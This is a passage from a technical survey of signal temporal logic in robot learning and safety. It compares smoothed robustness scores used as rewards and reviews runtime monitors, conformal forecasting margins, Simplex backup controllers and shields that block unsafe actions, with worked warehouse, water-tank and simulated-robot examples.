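| Classical minimum | yes | no | no, only to the lowest |
| LSE | no | yes | yes, but very weakly to clauses far above the lowest |
| Softmax-weighted | yes | except where clauses tie for lowest | yes, but sometimes in the wrong direction |
| AGM | yes | no, it jumps between failure and success | when the "and" holds; otherwise only to violated clauses |
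| SSS | no | yes | yes, but slightly in the wrong direction when clauses are far apart |

AGM's jump can be large. If the clearance score is 0.3 and the shelf score moves from zero to just above zero, AGM rises from 0 to 0.14.

Singh and Saha's own table of properties differs on LSE, listing it as failing to lift shadows and as staying between the lowest and highest clause. By the definitions, LSE does lift shadows, because raising one of n equal clauses by a small amount raises the score by about 1/n of that amount. Its score also falls below the lowest clause, as the 0.169 in the first table shows.

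### How gradients pass through a formula

Smoothness matters because many training methods use gradients, which measure how much the score would change if each reading changed slightly. *Back Propagation through STL Specifications*, by Leung, Arechiga and Pavone, introduced STLCG, a tool that turns a formula into a computation graph with the readings as inputs, a node for each operator, and the robustness score as output. Standard machine-learning software then works backwards from the score, multiplying by each node's derivative, to compute the gradients.

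A minimum passes the whole gradient to its lowest input. In the original warehouse run, the classical score of 0.2 depends only on the shelf margin at time 4, and the other nine margins get a gradient of zero. LSE divides the gradient among all the inputs in proportion to exp(−βρᵢ) for a minimum or exp(βρᵢ) for a maximum. With β = 10, the shelf margin at time 4 gets 0.62 of the gradient, the clearance at time 3 gets 0.25, the clearance at time 2 gets 0.09, and the other seven margins share the remaining 0.04.

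Those shares of the gradient always add up to one, which is a problem on long traces. With a large β, a few critical moments get nearly all of the gradient. When β = 10, a clearance reading one metre above the lowest gets about 1/22,000 of the lowest reading's share. With a small β, the gradient is spread more evenly, but each of a thousand similar readings gets only about a thousandth of it.

Some implementations make this worse. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) point out in *STLCG++* that STLCG processes a signal one reading at a time, combining each new reading with a running result. This is harmless with LSE, because nesting it gives the same answer as applying it once to everything, but the same isn't true of a plain softmax average. If twenty readings are equal, the first one processed passes through nineteen successive averages, so its share of the gradient is 1/2¹⁹, about two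 millionths, instead of 1/20. STLCG works backwards in time, so in this example the readings at the end of the run get the smallest shares.

STLCG++ computes all the time steps at once. It copies the signal into a grid with one column for each starting time, masks the entries outside the operator's interval, and takes the minimum or maximum of every column in parallel. In tests on six formulas and signals of up to 512 steps, this cut computing time on a graphics processor by about 95 per cent in one software library and 85 per cent in another. The grid takes memory proportional to the square of the signal's length, or its cube for "until". On an ordinary processor, one version of STLCG++ took about nine times as long as STLCG on an "until" formula. Kapoor and colleagues also offer a mask with soft edges, which lets gradient methods adjust the time limits in a formula as well as the trajectory.

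Following a robustness gradient doesn't guarantee that a trajectory will satisfy the formula. Kapoor and colleagues used robustness gradients to steer a diffusion model, which generates trajectories by gradually removing noise. The trajectories satisfied one formula 52 per cent of the time and another 62.5 per cent.

Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify *GradSTL*, a differentiable version of STL, and generated its code from the verified definitions. They proved that the code computes the correct derivative for any positive amount of smoothing, but their soundness theorem covers only the limit as the smoothing goes to zero. Unlike STLCG and STLCG++, GradSTL accepts unevenly spaced readings. It does this by representing whether a reading falls inside the interval as a number of seconds, and putting that number into the same minima and maxima as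 the margins. If a reading one second into an "always" interval misses its limit by 2.7 metres, it contributes −1 instead of −2.7 before smoothing. The sign is right, but the size of the score mixes seconds with metres.

A gradient used to train a policy must also pass through the physics. An early action affects the score only through the states that follow it, so its gradient is a product of many factors and can shrink to almost nothing. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (Zheng, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) describes smoothed gradients as concentrated on a few critical steps and vanishing over long trajectories. The paper addresses this by training a population of policies that share gradients while pushing one another towards different behaviour. This method had the highest mean success rate on five of six drone and robot-arm tasks.

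### Trials with learning robots

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested three scores on a simulated robot with a top speed of one unit per second. The robot had to keep returning to two nearby circles, leaving neither unvisited for more than four seconds. A learning algorithm can be drawn towards a solution that requires more speed than the robot has. The algorithm they used tried random variations of a controller and moved towards the better ones. It had either no guidance, weak guidance or strong guidance from a hand-designed controller. The table shows the percentage of 25 runs that ended in a feasible solution.

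| Score | No guidance | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Softmax-weighted | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The softmax-weighted score reached satisfaction 20 to 25 per cent faster than the classical one, but without guidance it led to the infeasible solution more often, in 21 runs against 15 on a single task. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that AGM's jumps disrupted the algorithm and that AGM rewards large improvements in one clause too much. When a clause fails, their printed formula for AGM counts positive scores, whereas the original counts negative ones. This may be a misprint, since they describe AGM as sound, but if their code used this formula, their results are not evidence against the original AGM score.

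Singh and Saha ran a larger comparison on six simulated robots that learn to move forward. The one-legged hopper's rule was

eventually[0,15] (speed > 0.5) and always[0,20] (height > 0.7 and |angle| < 1),

with intervals in time steps. The other rules were similar, except that the half-cheetah, a two-dimensional runner, had only a speed clause. They trained a controller with each score and tested it with 100 random seeds. The table gives the mean distance covered, with the number of tests that kept the safety clauses in brackets.

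| Robot | Classical | LSE | Softmax-weighted | AGM | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 307.7 | 111.9 | 471.3 | 406.3 | 541.9 |
| Hopper | 12.1 (99) | 0.0 (0) | 14.0 (100) | 12.7 (0) | 17.3 (100) |
| Ant | 35.0 (99) | 0.3 (100) | 38.6 (100) | 40.0 (100) | 85.0 (100) |
| Walker | 8.6 (99) | −0.1 (0) | −4.5 (94) | −0.1 (0) | 18.7 (100) |
| Swimmer | −1.6 (100) | 0.3 (100) | 0.1 (3) | 0.8 (100) | 7.2 (99) |
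| Humanoid | 6.7 (99) | 2.3 (100) | 7.9 (100) | 18.4 (100) | 26.8 (100) |

Every robot travelled farthest when trained on SSS, although none of the rules requires distance. "Eventually (speed > 0.5)" needs only one fast moment, and the classical score rewards only the fastest moment in the interval. SSS turns "eventually" into something close to the average speed, which suits a benchmark whose goal is to run as far as possible. Robots trained on the classical score were almost as safe, with at least 99 safe tests out of 100 wherever there was a safety clause. The walker trained on it even had a larger average classical margin for the whole rule, 0.71 against 0.59 with SSS.

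The 100 tests measure how much one trained controller varies, but a second training run might produce a quite different controller. In their study of longer training, Singh and Saha reported that a half-cheetah trained with SSS for the standard million steps covered 416.1, less than the 471.3 for the softmax-weighted score.

The comparison also put two of the competing scores at a disadvantage. LSE ran with β = 1, which lets the hopper's smoothed score fall more than 4 below the exact one, while the hopper's height margin is only around 0.5. For AGM, Singh and Saha report a score of −2.01 when the three predicates are −0.44, 0.52 and 0.90. AGM can't fall below its lowest input, so their implementation probably differs from the published definition.

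### Whether a training score has to be sound

Singh and Saha defend SSS by arguing that soundness doesn't matter in a reward. They point out that the same behaviour gets a negative score under a strict rule and a positive one under a relaxed rule, and an agent could learn it from either. An agent might even learn something useful from a rule that is impossible to satisfy.

This is a good argument against caring about where zero lies, since subtracting 0.5 from the score of every complete run changes many signs but not the ranking of the runs. However, SSS can rank a failed run above a successful one. It gives 0.073 to the run that stopped short of the shelf and only about 0.02 to a run that satisfies both clauses with margins of 0.02. A sound score can never do this, and an agent trained on an unsound score may learn to prefer the failure.

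Even the position of zero on the robustness scale can matter when a run may end early. Singh and Saha varied the speed threshold in the hopper's rule while training with SSS. At thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the hopper covered 15.9 and 20.7 metres and was safe in every test. At 1 and 2, it covered no distance and was never safe. They suggest that the high threshold made the hopper jump too fast and fall, but this doesn't fit with its covering no distance. Another possible explanation is that the hopper may have learned to fall immediately. The simulator normally ends a run when the hopper falls, so if the reward at each step is negative, falling immediately gives a higher total than staying upright and collecting more negative rewards.

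A designer can still train with one score and evaluate the result with another. Singh and Saha measure safety with the classical score, whichever score they trained with, and Zheng and colleagues train with LSE but evaluate with exact robustness.

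## Monitoring an agent while it runs

A runtime monitor has to evaluate a run before it ends. Two seconds into the warehouse run, the robot is a metre from the shelf and 0.9 metres from the nearest person. The rule requires it to stay at least half a metre from people and to come within 0.3 metres of the shelf by time 4. So far the robot has neither broken nor satisfied the rule, and the robustness score depends on future readings.

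The simplest way to score a formula about the future is to wait until its horizon has passed. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a software library that does this by rewriting the formula as one about the past. "If there is a request, a grant follows within five seconds" becomes "if there was a request five seconds ago, there has been a grant since." The score is exact but late by the length of the horizon. If the horizon is 70 seconds, the score arrives 70 seconds late, even if the robot broke the rule in the first second.

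### Bounds on the final score

*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes a monitor that computes a range for a run's final score at every step. The lower bound is the worst score that any continuation of the run could produce, and the upper bound is the best. The monitor uses a predicate's exact value for each reading that has arrived, and the full range of values the predicate can take for each future reading. It then applies the usual minima and maxima separately to the lower and upper bounds. For "not", it changes the signs of the bounds and swaps them.

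Suppose that no distance in the warehouse can exceed 20 metres. The clearance margin then always lies between −0.5 and 19.5, and the shelf margin between −19.7 and 0.3. The original run gives these ranges:

| Latest reading | "Always" clause | "Eventually" clause | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −2.7 to 0.3 | −2.7 to 0.3 |
| Time 1 | −0.5 to 0.9 | −1.7 to 0.3 | −1.7 to 0.3 |
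| Time 2 | −0.5 to 0.4 | −0.7 to 0.3 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| Time 3 | −0.5 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.5 to 0.3 |
| Time 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Success is certain once the lower bound is above zero, which in this run happens only at the last reading, because until then somebody could step in front of the robot. Failure can be certain sooner. If the person steps to within 0.4 metres at time 3, the range for the whole rule becomes −0.5 to −0.1. The upper bound is negative, so the monitor can report a violation one second before the run ends.

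The method is slower to recognise a missed deadline. If the robot stays 3 metres from the shelf, the upper bound remains at 0.3 until time 4, because the calculation allows for a jump of 3 metres between readings. A monitor that accounted for a top speed of one metre per second could report the failure at time 2, when the robot could get no closer than a metre by the deadline. *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) proposes a monitor that uses a model of the system and does part of the computation before the run.

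Deshmukh and colleagues state that their recursive rules give exactly the best and worst possible scores. This is true of the warehouse rule if the two distances can vary independently, but not of every formula. Suppose a robot's speed can range from 0 to 2 metres per second, and a rule requires it to stay below 0.5 and to exceed 1 at some point. No run can satisfy this rule, and the best possible score is −0.25. But the recursive upper bound starts at 0.5, because the calculation treats the speed in each clause as a separate quantity. The range still always contains the final score, so any verdict is correct, though it may come later than necessary.

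In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) compute these ranges while a reinforcement-learning agent runs. They note that a formula spanning a whole episode provides little information before the episode ends, and they prefer formulas with short horizons for guiding the agent during the episode.

### Rules that no finite run can settle

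If every time interval in a formula is bounded, the monitor will reach a verdict by the formula's horizon, but if any interval is unbounded, it may never reach one.

| Formula | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| always *clear* | no | yes |
| eventually *dock* | yes | no |
| (not *aisle*) until *dock* | yes | yes |
| always eventually *dock* | no | no |
| always (*request* implies eventually *grant*) | no | no |

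A formula is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle whether it holds. The last two formulas in the table are not monitorable.

A rule can be monitorable as a whole even though one of its clauses isn't. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. A monitor can report a violation as soon as the robot enters the busy conference room. But the robot can stop visiting one office without setting off an alarm, unless the designer adds a deadline, such as a visit to each office at least every ten minutes.

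Software may still return a number for a formula that can't be settled. For formulas without time limits, Deshmukh and colleagues calculate the score as if the run ended at the latest reading. The score of "always eventually p" then equals the current value of p. For "always eventually *dock*", the score would be positive whenever the robot was at the dock and negative whenever it was away, so it couldn't be used to tell whether the robot will keep coming back.

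### The cost of each new reading

To check whether a robot has kept its distance for the last minute, a monitor needs the minimum of all the readings in that minute. To avoid searching the whole window again after every reading, Deshmukh and colleagues adapt an algorithm by Daniel Lemire that stores only the readings that could still become the minimum. When a new reading arrives, the algorithm deletes every stored reading that is at least as high, since those are older and will leave the window first. It also deletes the oldest stored reading once that reading falls outside the window. The oldest reading still stored is therefore always the minimum.

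With a window of three readings, as the warehouse clearance margin falls from 1.5 to 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, each new reading replaces the one before, so the list never holds more than one number. The next margin, 0.6, joins 0.3 on the list because it may become the minimum after 0.3 leaves the window. Each reading enters the list once and leaves it once, so the average work per reading doesn't grow with window length. Memory use can still grow with it, because steadily rising readings all stay on the list. A ten-minute window with 100 readings per second could need 60,000 entries for a single operator. The interval method needs two such lists, one for lower bounds and one for upper bounds.

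Monitoring some formulas without time limits takes very little memory. For "p until q", Deshmukh and colleagues store two values from the run so far, the lowest score of p and the best score of any candidate moment for q.

One study measured how monitoring affected the running time of a detailed diesel engine simulation. For one requirement, 1,000 simulations took 33.4 hours without monitoring. The monitor ended 801 of them early, which cut the total to 26.2 hours. For a version of the requirement that never allowed an early end, monitoring raised the total only from 33.38 to 33.44 hours. In a second study, on a program that grades students' robot controllers, monitoring took less than 1 per cent of the simulation time in seven of nine tests. In the worst test, it took about 25 minutes of computation to save 6 minutes of simulation.

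RTAMT is fast enough for most robots. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that its slowest configuration takes about half a millisecond per reading on a desktop computer, and the C++ version runs roughly ten times faster than the Python one. RTAMT connects directly to the Robot Operating System, a software framework for robots. Breach, an older toolbox, also computes robustness scores, but engineers mainly use it to search simulations for inputs that make a system fail.

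### Forecasts with a margin for error

A monitor can warn earlier if it forecasts the rest of the run. Forecasts can be wrong, so Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, add a margin based on past forecasting errors. They train a neural network to predict future states from the states so far, then apply it to calibration runs, which are complete runs not used for training. For each calibration run, they subtract the actual robustness from the predicted robustness. A positive result means the forecast was too optimistic.

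Suppose there are 99 calibration runs and the designer wants 95 per cent coverage. The method sorts the 99 errors and picks the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.22, the monitor subtracts 0.22 from every forecast. Suppose it watches only the clearance clause of the warehouse rule and, at time 2, predicts a final robustness of 0.30. The lower bound is then 0.08, so the monitor can clear the run. At the same point, the interval method gives only the range −0.5 to 0.4 for the final robustness.

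The calculation works because the new run's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are ranked, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. That chance doesn't depend on how good the neural network is, though a poor one produces large errors and a margin too wide to be useful. At least 19 calibration runs are needed for 95 per cent coverage, because with fewer the required rank would be higher than the number of calibration errors.

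Lindemann and colleagues prove that at most 5 per cent of all runs are cleared by the monitor and still break the rule. They word their theorem as though a cleared run had at least a 95 per cent chance of satisfying the rule, but the proof does not establish this. If a monitor clears only 10 runs in every 100, as many as 5 of those 10 could break the rule.

Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which puts a margin around each predicted state and calculates the worst robustness within those margins. This shows which clause is at risk of being violated, but it needs far more data. For 95 per cent coverage over 200 future steps, it splits the 5 per cent error allowance into 200 parts, and each part requires at least 3,999 calibration runs.

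Both methods were tested on a simulated F-16 fighter, with the rule that it must not drop below 750 metres in the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs, the direct method's margin covered the error in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run that either method cleared satisfied the rule. The direct method was also tested on two lane-keeping controllers for a simulated car, with 200 calibration runs each. Its margin covered the error in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller. In one run that the monitor had cleared, a controller trained by imitation let the car leave the permitted part of the lane.

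### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the new run must be statistically indistinguishable from the calibration runs. Retraining the policy breaks this condition, and a new floor layout or a busier shift can break it too. For example, suppose a retrained robot moves twice as fast and the forecasting errors double. The correct margin is then 0.44, so the lower bound for a forecast of 0.30 should be −0.14. A monitor with the old margin would still report 0.08.

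Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, say that real-world settings frequently violate this assumption. They work on a related problem, learning STL formulas from data, and give more weight to the calibration runs that most resemble those in deployment. This requires some data from the deployment setting. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) instead describes widening the margin enough to cover any change up to a size the designer chooses in advance. The old calibration runs can't show whether that size is large enough.

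An alarm can also break the guarantee by changing what happens next. If nobody interrupted the calibration runs, they show only how the robot behaves when left alone. Once an alarm makes the robot brake or a person step back, the rest of the run no longer resembles the calibration runs. The designer could recalibrate on runs with the alarm active, but the new margin would change when the alarm goes off and therefore how the robot behaves. Interventions also make it harder to measure false alarms. If the robot brakes and nothing happens, the record doesn't show whether it would otherwise have hit someone.

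A third problem is that the guarantee in Lindemann and colleagues' method applies only to a forecast made at one preset time. A monitor that makes a new forecast every second has many chances to be wrong, so the probability that at least one bound fails during a run can be well above 5 per cent.

### Reading predicates from images

So far, the monitor has received the distances as numbers. A robot with only a camera has to estimate them, and the estimates have errors of their own. (Software agents avoid this step when their tool calls are already text that a monitor can read.)

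In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to estimate seven safety margins from small overhead images. Their rules, such as "the robot has kept its distance for the last 16 steps", concern only the recent past, so the monitor doesn't have to forecast. One version, the rolling monitor, estimates the current margins at each step, stores them and combines them by taking the usual minima and maxima. The other, the semantic-basis monitor, directly estimates the minimum or maximum over each time window.

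In both versions, conformal calibration determines how much to subtract from each estimate. "And" takes the minimum of its inputs and "or" takes the maximum, so lowering the inputs can't raise the result. Combining the lowered estimates therefore gives a lower bound for any rule that joins them with "and" and "or", so engineers can change the rule without retraining the network.

The semantic-basis monitor was better for long windows. In a simulation of a robot crossing the paths of three pedestrians, the robot satisfied a 16-step rule at almost every step. The rolling monitor had to subtract 2.25 and certified 60 per cent of the steps as safe, while the semantic-basis monitor subtracted 0.56 and certified 87 per cent.

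Hoxha and colleagues also used recorded traffic from Waymo, a self-driving car company, but rendered overhead images from the data instead of using camera footage. One rule held in 96 per cent of the steps. The semantic-basis monitor certified 85 per cent of all steps as safe, and 98.5 per cent of those certificates were correct. But it also certified nearly a third of the steps in which the rule was broken. Because violations were rare, this is compatible with a guarantee of 90 per cent coverage at a random time.

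A stricter guarantee, which covers every step of an episode at once, produced no false certificates in the tests, but it reduced the share of steps that the semantic-basis monitor certified from 85 to 52 per cent. For another rule, which held in 62 per cent of the steps, the share certified fell from 33 to 4 per cent.

### Embedding temporal logic

Some conditions, such as "the gripper is holding the cup", are hard to express as a distance or a speed. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer specify them with example images. A pretrained neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for similar scenes. A predicate is true if the current camera image's embedding is within a set distance of an example's embedding. The designer combines these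 predicates with "always", "eventually" and "until", as in LTL, and the monitor can compute robustness as in STL.

In one case, the rule is that an object must always remain ungrasped, and the example images show it ungrasped. Over four frames, the distances to the nearest example image are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting these from the threshold of 0.409 gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The last margin is negative, so the monitor reports a violation at the fourth frame, when the robot grasps the object. The distances are between embeddings, so they and the margins have no physical unit.

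The threshold has to be set from labelled data. It can be chosen to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the monitor detects). Alternatively, a conformal threshold is loose enough that in, say, 90 per cent of new runs, the monitor detects every frame in which the predicate is true. Kapoor and colleagues recommend the conformal threshold for safety, but it is not the cautious choice for every rule. A loose threshold catches more dangers if the predicate describes a danger. In the grasping example, the predicate describes the safe condition, so a loose threshold makes the monitor more likely to miss a grasp.

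The first test of the method used a simulated car that had to reach some goal areas and avoid another area. The F1 score was 0.85 for reaching a goal and 0.80 for the area to avoid. The conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 for the goal but lowered it from 0.94 to 0.92 for the area to avoid.

The next tests used simulated robot arms and compared the method with two learned failure detectors that use no logic. PCA-kmeans groups the embeddings from successful runs into clusters and measures how far a new image is from the nearest cluster. The other detector, logpZO, learns which embeddings are common and flags unusual ones. The table shows F1 scores.

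| Detector | Average | Pick and place | Stacking blocks | Sorting blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding temporal logic, F1 threshold | 0.817 | 0.961 | 0.897 | 0.593 |
| Embedding temporal logic, conformal threshold | 0.789 | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.556 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.751 | 0.815 | 0.852 | 0.585 |
| logpZO | 0.790 | 0.992 | 0.844 | 0.534 |

The logic gives at most a small advantage in accuracy here, and with the conformal threshold it is no better than logpZO on average. Its larger advantage is that an alarm identifies the condition that failed. The logic can also check order, and in the pick-and-place task it correctly found that the grasp came before the placement in all 24 test runs. The detectors without logic only report that a scene looks unusual, but they can flag a problem that no designer thought to write a rule for.

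Kapoor and colleagues also tested their method on five recordings of real robots from the DROID dataset. It had a mean F1 score of 0.813, against 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. Their method identified the order of the steps correctly in four recordings and failed in the other, where different steps looked alike. Five recordings are very few, and Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well current models would monitor agents.

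### What happens after an alarm

The least intrusive response is to log the alarm for engineers. Logs are more useful if each component has its own rule. Yamaguchi and colleagues monitored a simulated household robot with separate rules for its perception, route planner and motor controller, and another against collisions. When they deliberately broke the planner, the robot hit a desk. The planner's rule was violated before the collision rule, while the rules for perception and control still held, which pointed to the planner as the source of the fault.

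Stopping is the obvious response for a slow warehouse robot, but it can be dangerous for a car on a motorway and impossible for an aeroplane. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, instead keeps a second controller ready. The main controller can be a complex, unverified neural network. The backup is simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly, and it may only slow the robot down and steer it away from people. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the backup when necessary.

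The decision module must switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a violation. A robot that moves at one metre per second and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop. To stay half a metre from a stationary person, it has to start braking when the gap is 1.5 metres. An interval monitor that waits until a violation is certain would switch too late. The decision module therefore needs a stricter rule than the original, based on what the backup can do from the current state.

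A conformal lower bound can provide an earlier trigger. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, the system overrides the learned controller when the worst-case robustness falls below zero. A negative lower bound means only that a violation can't be ruled out from the forecast, so false alarms are likely. The original warehouse run had a robustness of 0.2, so with a margin of 0.22, even a perfect forecast would give a lower bound of −0.02. The backup would then take over from a robot that was about to complete its task safely.

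## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield leaves the learned policy in charge and removes only the actions that could make a violation unavoidable. It interferes less than the Simplex architecture, which hands control of the whole robot to a backup controller. For example, if three corridors lead out of a junction and the robot could get trapped with a person in one of them, the shield rules out that corridor and the policy chooses between the other two.

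A monitor would only report the danger at the junction, and a penalty would lower the robot's reward for getting too close to a person. But the robot has to get too close, probably many times, before it learns from the penalty, and even then it may incur the penalty to deliver faster. A shield works from the first step of training if it has a model of what each action could lead to.

### From a formula to a set of permitted actions

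*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields from earlier work on reactive systems to reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn which filling levels use the least energy. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

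With one step per second, the rule in LTL is

always (level > 0) and always (level < 100) and always ((*open* and next *closed*) implies (next next *closed* and next next next *closed*)),

plus a mirror image of the last clause for opening the valve. This is a safety property, so a finite automaton can detect every violation when it happens. The automaton has to remember the valve's setting and whether that setting has lasted one second, two seconds or longer.

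The synthesis algorithm also needs an abstraction, a second automaton that describes what the tank can do. The abstraction contains the flow rates but leaves out the heater. It only needs to list what is possible, without probabilities. The algorithm pairs the states of the two automata and treats the result as a game. The agent sets the valve, and an opponent chooses any flows that the abstraction allows. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The tank game has 602 states.

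The algorithm then works backwards from the lost positions. Suppose the level is measured in whole litres, so 1 to 99 is safe. If the tank holds 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for one more second, the agent has already lost, because 2 more litres could arrive. The agent has also lost at 96 litres if the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, because the opponent can bring the tank to 98 with one second left. The same reasoning applies when the tank is emptying, except that it loses at most 1 litre per second.

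| Seconds the valve must still keep its setting | Lost if open, at or above | Lost if closed, at or below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 2 | 96 | 2 |
| 3 | 94 | 3 |

The remaining states form the winning region, where the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to another state in this region. The valve must hold each new setting for three seconds, so the shield's limits are in the last row. The agent can't open the valve above 93 litres or close it below 4.

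Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no run under the shield breaks the rule and that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, allowing that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

Both proofs depend on the abstraction being right. If a faulty pipe delivers 3 litres per second, the agent can open the valve at 93 litres and flood the room. The construction counts any event outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, since nobody can plan for events it excludes. The shield permits every action once the game is won, so it stops blocking actions just when the abstraction proves wrong. An engineer would probably want an alarm at that point.

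### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A pre-emptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, so it needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. A post-posed shield lets the policy choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe, so it also works with a finished policy that was never designed for a shield.

A shield can replace an unsafe action with any safe one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a fixed action such as braking, the available action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the policy rates highest.

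When a shield corrects actions during training, the designer has to decide what the policy should learn from each correction. Suppose the policy chooses "open" at 95 litres and the shield keeps the valve closed. The designer can punish that choice or give it the reward that "closed" earned. If "open" receives that reward, the policy learns to rate both actions equally at 95 litres and may keep choosing "open". A punished policy tends to avoid opening the valve there, but nothing guarantees that it always will. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

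The policy can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. In a simulated grid where a robot had to avoid walls and another moving agent, only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the best route. In a driving simulation, an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations of two rules about when to surface and did not affect the score.

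Few researchers in reinforcement learning use shields. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to a lack of convenient tools and the difficulty of writing the model a shield needs. Their library, TempestPy, connects shields to a standard interface for training environments. The user still has to supply the model and a function that maps each observation to one of the model's states. A mistake in that function can make the shield evaluate actions for the wrong state.

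### When every action carries some risk

A worst-case game may be too strict for a warehouse. If somebody could step out from behind any shelf at any moment, the only winning strategy may be to stay parked. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore replace the opponent with probabilities, which they estimate by observing how the other agents tend to move. A model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in an MDP, then computes the risk of each action. This risk is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and makes the safest possible choices afterwards.

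The shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk available, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If a robot at a junction can wait, take a side aisle or take the main aisle, the lowest risk available is the smallest of the risks of those three actions.

| Action | Risk | δ = 1 (limit 1%) | δ = 0.2 (limit 5%) | δ = 0.04 (limit 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
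| Wait | 1% | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Side aisle | 4% | blocked | permitted | permitted |
| Main aisle | 20% | blocked | blocked | permitted |

Because the limit is relative, the shield always permits at least one action, but the same δ can be lax in one place and strict in another. At a crowded exit where even waiting has a risk of 10 per cent, δ = 0.2 permits actions with a risk of up to 50 per cent. Where waiting is safe, the limit is zero for any positive δ, and the shield blocks every action that carries any risk. Pranger and Könighofer use a fixed limit and, if no action meets it, allow the least risky ones.

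Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated forklift truck that had to deliver packages without hitting other trucks. Without a shield, the truck completed 16 per cent of its training runs. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31 per cent, and shielding eight raised it to 71 per cent. In the game Pac-Man, a shield that forecast ten steps ahead raised the share of games won on a small map with one ghost from 4 to 84 per cent. On the largest map, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because the ten-step forecast came too late to keep the ghosts from encircling it.

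### Small risks that add up

The risk of a violation over a whole run can be much higher than the limit set for each step. If every step independently has a 1 per cent chance of a violation, a run of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Jansen and colleagues calculate risk beyond the next step, but they assume that the agent will behave as safely as possible after it. They warn that a series of bad choices can still make a violation likely.

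*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that translates easily to the warehouse. A robot has to pass three crossings. At each of the first two, it can take a shortcut with a 10 per cent chance of collision or a detour with none. At the third, it can't avoid a 10 per cent chance of collision. The lowest possible risk for the run is therefore 10 per cent.

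With δ = 0.5, the limit is 20 per cent. Taking the first shortcut has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 per cent, so the shield permits it. The calculation is the same at the second crossing, so the shield permits that shortcut too. A robot that takes both has a risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent. If the specification allows a total risk of 20 per cent, the robot can take only one shortcut, so the shield has to record whether the robot has already taken one.

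Ideally, a shield would bring every policy within the risk limit and never interfere with a policy already within it. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield, even one with a perfect memory, does both.

Their proof uses an MDP with five states. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into the left or the right corridor, and in each it can drive carefully, with no risk, or recklessly, with a certain collision. The limit on collision risk is 50 per cent. A policy that is reckless in only one corridor has a risk of exactly 50 per cent, so the shield should allow it. A policy that is reckless in both always collides. But in any one run the shield observes the robot in only one corridor. If it blocks reckless driving in either corridor, it interferes with an acceptable policy, and if it blocks neither, it allows the policy that always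 collides. With a limit of zero this conflict disappears, because reckless driving is never acceptable, and the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues achieves both aims.

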